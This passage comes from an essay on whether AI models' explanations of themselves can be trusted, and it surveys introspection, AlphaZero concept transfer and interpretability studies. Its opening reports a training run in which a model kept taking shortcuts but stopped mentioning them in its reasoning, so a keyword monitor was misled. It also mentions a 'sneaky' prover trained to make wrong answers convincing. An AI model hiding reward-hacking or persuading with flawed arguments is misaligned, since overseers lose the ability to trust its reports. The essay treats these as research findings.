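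If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought its behavior was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect in other models, since a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning as effectively by not mentioning the shortcut as by giving it up.

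A store's record of a model's origin should include whether its developers rewarded or penalized the text of its reasoning. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an account that shows no problems came from a model that reasons well or from one that learned in training to leave things out.

### Training a model to describe itself

Researchers have also tried rewarding explanations for accuracy instead of appearance. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its answers, then trained a copy of the model to predict the results.

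In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. In a second task, they replaced part of the model's internal state. For example, while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", they might insert the state from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether this would change the answer, perhaps to Italy. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right for Qwen3-8B.

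| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The researchers had arranged the hints so that about half changed the answer, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. The copy's lead over Llama suggests that it used information about its own workings that another model could not easily learn from examples.

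Even so, the trained copy gave a wrong or incomplete account of the hint's effect in one case out of six. A store could determine the effect correctly by deleting the hint and running the model again, which takes one more query. Trained explanations would be more useful when the experiment takes a lot of resources or when too many possible influences exist to test one by one. Li and colleagues themselves say that, when the stakes are high, people must always check such explanations against more rigorous methods.

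### Reporting a change made inside the model

A model could describe itself accurately just by repeating what its training data say about language models. To rule this out, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed something inside the model and tested whether its report changed too. The method takes the model's internal numbers when it reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for similar requests about other words. This leaves a pattern *v* that stands for bread. While the model answers an unrelated question, the researcher adds the pattern to its internal state *h*:

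h′ = h + α · v

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey tested whether the model detects an "injected thought" and, if so, whether it can identify what the thought is about. The injected pattern makes the word "bread" more likely anyway, so merely talking about bread would be little evidence of detection. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

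At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The released Claude models, including Opus 4.1, produced no false alarms in a combined 100 trials without an injection. Some failures were odd, such as a response that denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. When the model succeeded, it often added details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey warns it may have made up.

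In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Among coherent responses, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54 percent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple." It seems the model could often detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

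Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. There was also some bias towards answering "yes". At one setting, Qwen with an injection answered yes 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than that, so the bias does not explain the whole effect, but it probably inflates the detection rate.

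A model's reports also depend on its training and its prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that almost always denied injections. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals in Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Before its final training, the same model claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one.

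At a false alarm rate of 7.3 percent, most alarms would be false in a store where real disturbances are rare. If one query in 100 involves a disturbance, 10,000 queries would produce about 64 correct alarms and 723 false ones. Even a correct alarm would show only that something unusual had happened inside the model, not why it gave its answer.

### People do this too

Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their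 behavior by thinking of a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the shoppers could not have noticed the effect of position, because each had made only one choice and the effect was visible only when many shoppers were compared. Ben Newell and David Shanks later added that position may not have been anyone's reason. Someone who looks at the pairs from left to right, and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last, will end up with the rightmost pair. Shoppers might have been able to report that rule if the researchers had asked about it.

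Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a task, and much less accurately when they explain themselves later. This resembles the difference between a model's written reasoning and its later explanations. But the Google run shows that a developer can make the written reasoning a worse account of the model's reasons by training on it.

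People can also defend choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had not chosen. Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When the researchers forced the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, the model later described it as an accident. When they also injected the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier state, it described the word as intentional.

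These experiments support part of the comparison with human experts. Our trust in a toxicologist does not usually depend on their being able to describe what went on in their brain, so a model's inability to do so is a poor reason to exclude it. Quan Cheng goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), arguing that a model we could fully explain would be equivalent to a set of rules, and that rule-based systems have proved weaker than language models. But the weakness of the rules people have managed to write does not show that no larger set could match a model. Cheng also cites Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which is a good reason to excuse an expert who says "I can't explain it" but not one who gives a false explanation.

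The comparison with people is a weaker reason to rely on a model's account of itself. The experiments on people mostly involved trivial choices, and they don't show how often a toxicologist is mistaken about why they called a chemical mutagenic. We can know more about such mistakes in models, because researchers can run a model on the same question with and without a hint, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

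### Reasons that stand on their own

Haiku's explanation of its sum was a good argument for the answer, though it was a false description of how the model calculated it. Six and nine make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and three, five and one make nine. Anyone who follows these steps has a reason to believe that the answer is 95, whatever happened inside the model. Similarly, if a model's explanation is that an impurity is mutagenic because it contains an aromatic amino group, a chemist can look for the group and check what is known about it. Lawyers cross-examining an expert also test the expert's reasons against the facts of the case.

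Checking the model's argument can work even when the model hides what influenced it. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so any argument for a hinted answer had to contain a mistake or a gap. Someone who knew the subject could have found it without knowing about the hint. But most users of a general-purpose store know less about the subject, and OpenAI's "sneaky" prover showed that training can make wrong solutions more convincing. If the model's only reason is that the molecule resembles other mutagens in some way it can't specify, there is no argument to check, and the user has to rely on the model's track record.

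Hidden influences also matter when a user treats the model as a second opinion. In the earlier example, a network was right 90 percent of the time and a user 70 percent, and when they agreed independently they were right about 95 percent of the time. Suppose the user mentions their opinion first, and the model switches to it in 30 percent of the cases where they would have disagreed. They now agree on 762 questions out of 1,000 instead of 660, but only 651 of those answers are right, or about 85 percent, so their agreement is less reliable than the model's unprompted answer alone, which is right 90 percent of the time.

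A user would learn from a faithful account that the model had followed their opinion, but the store doesn't have to rely on such an account. It can remove the opinion before sending the question to the model, or ask the question both with and without the opinion and report any difference in the answers.

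## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its network may contain knowledge that people lack, but it doesn't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find some of that knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best players. Their study is probably the most direct test of whether people can learn to use knowledge from an opaque network.

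AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to explore continuations before choosing a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found many human chess concepts inside the network. Researchers can label positions that contain a known concept and search the network for a matching pattern, but Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that nobody could label in advance.

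### A direction in the network

When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. One of the late layers that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, which is a list of 16,384 weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. This approach has worked for many human concepts, but it would miss any concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

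To find a direction without labels, the researchers compared lines of play. AlphaZero's search picks one line and rejects others. If the chosen line follows a plan, whatever the plan aims for should be more present along that line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for weights *v* that

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as printed, so a working version must require some minimum gap between the two sides.

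Suppose a layer had only three activations and the required gap was 1. After one move, the activations are (3, 5, 2) in the chosen line and (3, 3, 1) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 2). The second activation is 2 higher in the chosen line both times, so the smallest weights that work are (0, 0.5, 0). The chosen line then scores 2.5 and 3, and the rejected line scores 1.5 and 2.

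A single pair of lines would fit a huge number of possible directions, so the researchers added rejected lines that branched off later. They left out pairs whose two lines the search rated about equally. They also started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 percent against the other, so these positions probably required something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

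### Filtering the candidates

Many directions found this way fit only one position or match a concept people already know. Schut and colleagues first kept only those they could teach to another network. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it also separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

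The student network learned faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The researchers then checked whether a concept was new to people by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games. They found the main directions along which each set varies, and gave each concept a novelty score:

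min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uᵢʰ are the main directions in the human games, and the uᵢᵃ are those in AlphaZero's. Each half of the formula measures how much of *v* remains after subtracting the best-fitting combination of one set of directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than the human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which eliminated another 27.1 percent. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

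The second filter is weaker than it sounds, because a concept can pass even if human games reproduce it almost as well as AlphaZero's games do, and because grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games.

### Four players and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts that the others did not see, with about four puzzles per concept in each test:

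1. The player tried to solve a first set of puzzles.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player tried to solve a new set of puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
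|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, although the detour looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which most players would consider a bad trade. White is better after the trade, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its original square. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson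 and two of four afterwards.

The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural" and "very complicated". One player explained that a quiet queen move in one of the puzzles was useful because it stopped a knight from advancing and protected a pawn. So a player could give ordinary chess reasons for a particular move even though nobody had put the concept behind it into words.

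### What the players may have learned

The study is too small to show how well this kind of teaching works, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error seems too small. Players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, so the usual standard error across concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

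The researchers also report no control group, which is a bigger problem. A player who has just seen a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong might start looking for unnatural moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players look for such moves anyway. Their student networks give some reason for concern. Training the networks on a concept's positions improved their play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what they learned from the concept's positions was evidently general.

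A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes another test, in which people predict whether a machine's concept is present in new examples. A general habit of distrusting natural moves would not help a player tell one AlphaZero concept from another.

Schut and colleagues also could not say exactly what the concepts were. They describe one as roughly maneuvering pieces across the whole board. They discuss two puzzles for another, the concept behind the bishop move, and admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear. They linked some new concepts to known ones, such as control of space, but these links only hint at what the new concepts mean. Part of the difficulty may be that they looked in late layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied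 a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

If the lessons worked, the grandmasters learned concepts that the network used without any explanation, and they could explain those concepts only partly. This helps the grandmasters, but an editor still couldn't write the concepts into a knowledge store as rules. The store could keep the example positions for each concept under a number instead of a name, and anyone could check the solutions with a strong chess program.

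### Why chess was a good place to try

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that few fields combine formal rules, highly developed human expertise, superhuman machines and decisions that outsiders can check. The chess study depended on all four, and a general-purpose store can seldom count on having them all.

Because the rules of chess let a computer play out any line exactly, the researchers could compare chosen lines with rejected ones. A network that returns "mutagenic, 0.87" produces no rejected alternatives to compare. In medicine, nobody can replay a patient's illness with a different treatment.

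Chess also has a clear measure of success. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that a player who matches its move has probably found a good one. Mathematicians who simplify AI proofs can check their work even more reliably with a program like Lean, but biologists have no comparable check on the predicted function of an unfamiliar protein.

The learners were also exceptional, since a world champion can look at a line of moves and work out what it achieves. Most users of a general-purpose store are not experts in the subject they ask about. Schut and colleagues suspect that other people would need different teaching.

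### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers mostly test scientific models as predictors rather than as sources of new concepts. That has begun to change. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to learn from Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

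The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as features similar to those in the traces of Claude. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly related to the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation (chemical marks on DNA), not to fragment length.

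To test the idea without the network, they built a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 measurements, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people, and tested the result on 25 people from a different study. It scored an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A similar model based on methylation scored 0.55, and one that combined fragment length with methylation and cell type scored 0.84.

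With only 25 people, the 95 percent interval for the fragment model runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the interval for the methylation model overlaps most of it. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and says that tests on larger groups are under way. These cautions are hard to reconcile with Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, which calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. The result is a promising hypothesis for now, but it has an advantage over the chess concepts because the researchers could put it into words, and other laboratories can measure fragment lengths without using Pleiades.

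### Patterns in hospital records

A much larger attempt followed in November 2026. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They then tested whether each feature was associated with any of 141 diseases and other outcomes one to four years later.

That made 604,185 tests. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, about 30,000 would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of tests. They found 4,463 associations, involving 397 features, and checked them on patients who had played no part in the search:

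| Patients | Associations that held up |
|---|---|
| Separate group at the original site | 69.3% |
| Second site | 74.3% |
| Third site, in another state (scans and reports only) | 54.7% |

An association can hold everywhere and still be misleading. Fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer, for example, but scarring of the liver can cause both. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for related features and for factors such as age and smoking, only 26.8 percent of the associations remained at the original site. Of the 68 associations involving fluid in the abdomen, 54 disappeared. The adjustment covers only what the researchers measured, so even the remaining associations may not be causal.

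To see whether the features added anything to published knowledge, they had an AI agent screen 342,647 papers for known markers of 21 outcomes. It found 411 markers that they could test in their own data. On new patients, models built from these markers had an average AUC of 0.749, and adding ten Glyph features for each outcome raised it to 0.774. This modest gain suggests that the models contain some useful information missing from the published markers.

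Like the chess concepts, the most widely predictive feature has no clear description. I87, a pattern in CT scans around the liver and bile ducts, is associated with 96 of the 141 outcomes. Of these associations, 93 replicated at the second site, and 52 remained at the original site after the adjustment. Patients with the pattern have often had their gallbladder removed, but neither this nor liver disease fully explains the associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to recognize a sign of disease that doctors have never described.

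People may learn less about causes from other models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells and found plenty of organized biological knowledge in them, but little about how genes control one another.

A store could admit I87 as a predictor, with its results at each site and a note that nobody knows what it represents. A doctor could use it to estimate risk, but would have no reason to think that treating whatever causes the pattern would help. The method from the chess study might be worth trying. Radiologists could study scans in which the pattern is strong or weak, then try to sort new ones. If they succeeded, they might work out what they were seeing.
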